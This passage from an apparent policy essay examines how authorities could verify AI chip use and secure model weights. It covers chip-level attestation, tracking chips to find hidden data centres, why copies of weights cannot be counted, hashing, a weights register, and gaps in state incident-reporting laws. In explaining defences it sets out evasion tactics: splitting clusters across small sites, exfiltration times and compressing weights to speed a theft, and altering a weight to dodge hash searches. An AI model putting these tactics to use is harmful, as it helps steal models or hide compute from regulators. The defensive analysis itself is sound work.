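| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Simple to start, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, computers and communications | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

The chip-based layer starts with secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. That software could record which programs the chip runs and sign the record. Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data that neither can read. By 2025, Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore had built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute had tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging,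 but all the participants wanted it to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how well the technology would work against a holder that tries to cheat.

Taps and sensors suit existing chips better because engineers could add them after the chips are made. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one type of secure add-on processor could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. They judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology.

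These judgements assume an adversary with the resources of a major government. A national regulator that supervises a company can compel documents, interview staff under oath and prosecute people who lie, so it could accept a less secure meter or tap. Whistleblower programmes are a sensible first step for either kind of authority, and the laws in California and Illinois already protect some employees who report dangers.

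The layers only help if they cover every way to cheat. A developer can lie about a declared run, do undeclared work on declared chips, or use undeclared chips. If the chances of detection are 95%, 80% and 20% respectively, a rational cheat will use undeclared chips, so spending more on re-running declared work would be largely wasted.

### Hidden data centres

A cluster of 10,000 chips that uses 12 megawatts may stand out in electricity records, though many factories use as much. It is harder to find if the owner splits it into 20 sites that each have 500 chips and use 0.6 megawatts. Methods for training across distant sites make such a split more practical.

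Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, and every hidden data centre needs them. A list of missing chips also lets the authority calculate how much computing someone could be hiding. For example, 50,000 missing chips of the kind in the example could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough to pass the American states' threshold.

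Comparing only totals is too crude for this purpose. The typical error in the earlier comparison of a million shipped units with declarations was about 12,600 units, but 2,500 hidden chips could perform 10^25 operations in under four months. The authority would need to match serial numbers and then follow up on the chips that nobody can show it.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two could reveal undeclared chips. If a site declares 5,000 chips but uses enough electricity for 10,000, either the owner has left some out or the building has another large load. The figures should come from customs and the grid operator, not from the owner.

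### Why nobody can count copies of weights

Model weights have no serial number and, unlike chips, can be in more than one place at a time. A thief who copies them leaves the original where it was, so the holder can still produce every file in its inventory, and a check of existence will never reveal the theft.

An authority can't calculate a supply balance for model weights either. Only one company can hold a given chip, but a weights file can be copied a thousand times without any purchase, shipment or customs form. Even honest holders may not know how many copies exist. If a company serves a model from 10,000 chips and each copy needs 8 of them, 1,250 copies are in the chips' memory at once, and the number changes with demand. Backups add more. A register should therefore record the places and systems where copies may exist, rather than a count that would soon be wrong.

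Copying is also fast. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight, and a network link running at 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in about 13 minutes. A thief can shrink the file to a quarter of that size by storing each weight less precisely, often with only a modest loss of quality, which cuts the transfer to a little over three minutes. Someone inside the building could instead copy the file to a portable drive.

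Slowing the connection gives staff a reasonable chance to notice a theft, because copying the full file at 10 megabits a second takes about nine days. But a popular chatbot may have to send out text faster than that. If it serves 100,000 people at once and sends each of them 200 bytes a second, its normal traffic is 160 megabits a second. A thief who could use a link of that capacity would need about 14 hours. The limit therefore works best for storage systems that serve no customers.

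### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and with modern methods nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same code. A developer can therefore register the hash of its weights with an authority without handing over the weights. If an inspector later calculates the same hash from a file on the developer's server, that file is the declared one.

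Safety tests need this link because a developer could give testers one version of a model and sell customers another. If the testers record the hash of the version they examined, and the chips that serve customers sign the hash of the weights they load, the authority can compare the two. The comparison is only as secure as the chips' signing keys and software. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

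A matching hash doesn't show that the file is the only copy. The match would be the same if ten other companies had the file too.

Hashes are also a poor way to find stolen copies, because any change to the file gives a different hash. A thief can alter one of the 500 billion weights with no noticeable effect on the model, and a search for the original hash will miss the copy. Retraining or compressing a model also changes its hash, so each version needs its own entry and a link to the version it came from. These links also help show whether a model exceeds the threshold in the American state laws, which count later training. An original run of 0.8 × 10^26 operations and further training of 0.3 × 10^26 add up to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold of 10^26.

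If investigators obtain a suspicious file, they can compare its weights directly with the originals. A lightly modified copy will usually be very similar. But investigators need the file first, and someone who has stolen weights is unlikely to publish them.

### What a weights register can support

A register of weights can show who was responsible for the known copies and whether their protection worked when someone tested it, but it can't show that no unknown copies exist.

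| Entry | How an outsider can test it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each version | Calculate it again from the file | Other copies |
| Storage sites, including backups | Visit the sites and examine the systems | Storage that nobody declared |
| Named custodians and people with access | Compare the list with the access settings and payroll | Stolen or shared passwords |
| Access logs | Compare them with a second log that the same administrators can't edit | Copying by a route with no log |
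| Security tests | Hire outsiders to try to remove a decoy file | Methods that the testers didn't try |
| Theft reports | Look for signs of theft in the logs and test results | Thefts that nobody noticed |

Comparing the access list with payroll takes little effort and may reveal many discrepancies, as the list of former staff did for the nuclear regulator's laptops. An account that still works six months after its owner left is a clear failure, even if nobody has used it.

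Tests with a decoy file serve the same purpose as planted replicas in a warehouse. The testers put a worthless file of the right size among the real ones and try to get it out, without telling the developer's security staff when they will do so. If all 20 attempts fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be about 14%, and a more skilled attacker might succeed every time. The register should therefore record what the testers tried and how long they had, because "passed" could describe a week of serious effort or a single afternoon's work.

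Current laws cover parts of this. California and Illinois require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and from 2028 the Illinois auditor should be able to check whether a company follows its own framework. But because the company writes the framework, it can make compliance easy by promising little.

In both California's law and the engrossed Illinois text, theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a rival company stole a model and used it to write software, that provision wouldn't require a report. A National Law Review summary of New York's law, apparently based on an earlier text, lists theft, accidental release and escape of weights without mentioning injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version aligned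 some key definitions with California's, so the narrower wording may also apply in New York.

A better rule would require companies to report the theft itself, because injuries from a stolen model may come months later and be impossible to trace to it. Nobody can recall the copy, so the report is mainly useful for warning other developers, finding the weakness and preparing for misuse. California allows 15 days from discovery, which is too long to wait before warning other developers about an attack that might take 13 minutes. Even 72 hours is slow. But a first report within a day would often contain mistakes, so the law should let companies correct them without penalty.

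If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, so listing custodians and keeping access logs would protect nothing. A hash is still useful because people who download the model can use it to check that nobody has altered the weights.

### A list that could help thieves

A thief who obtained a full register of model weights would learn where the files are, who can open them and which defences failed their last test. Holders therefore have a stronger objection to filing one than the usual complaint about paperwork, because a leak could lead to the theft that the register is meant to prevent.

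Some of the information is more dangerous to disclose than the rest. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns large clusters as much less sensitive than declarations of what the clusters do, which would include weights and algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A foreign intelligence service probably already knows where the largest data centres are. The names of the 30 people who can copy a model would be far more valuable to it, because it could bribe or threaten them.

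The central register could therefore contain only the hash of each version, the legal owner, one official contact and the date and type of the last security test. The developer would keep the names, exact storage sites and test results on its own premises, where cleared inspectors could read them. Similarly, the Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on site, and lets the state withhold unredacted audit reports from public records requests.

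If the developer keeps the detailed list, it could rewrite the list before a visit. A hash can also guard against this. Every month the developer adds a long random number to the list, calculates the hash of the whole file and sends only the hash to the authority. When inspectors arrive, they calculate the hash again. If someone has since removed a storage site or an employee from that month's list, the hashes won't match. The random number stops anyone who steals the register from guessing names and testing the guesses against the hash. The hash can't reveal a site that the developer never listed, so inspectors still have to compare the list with network plans, payroll and what they find in the building.
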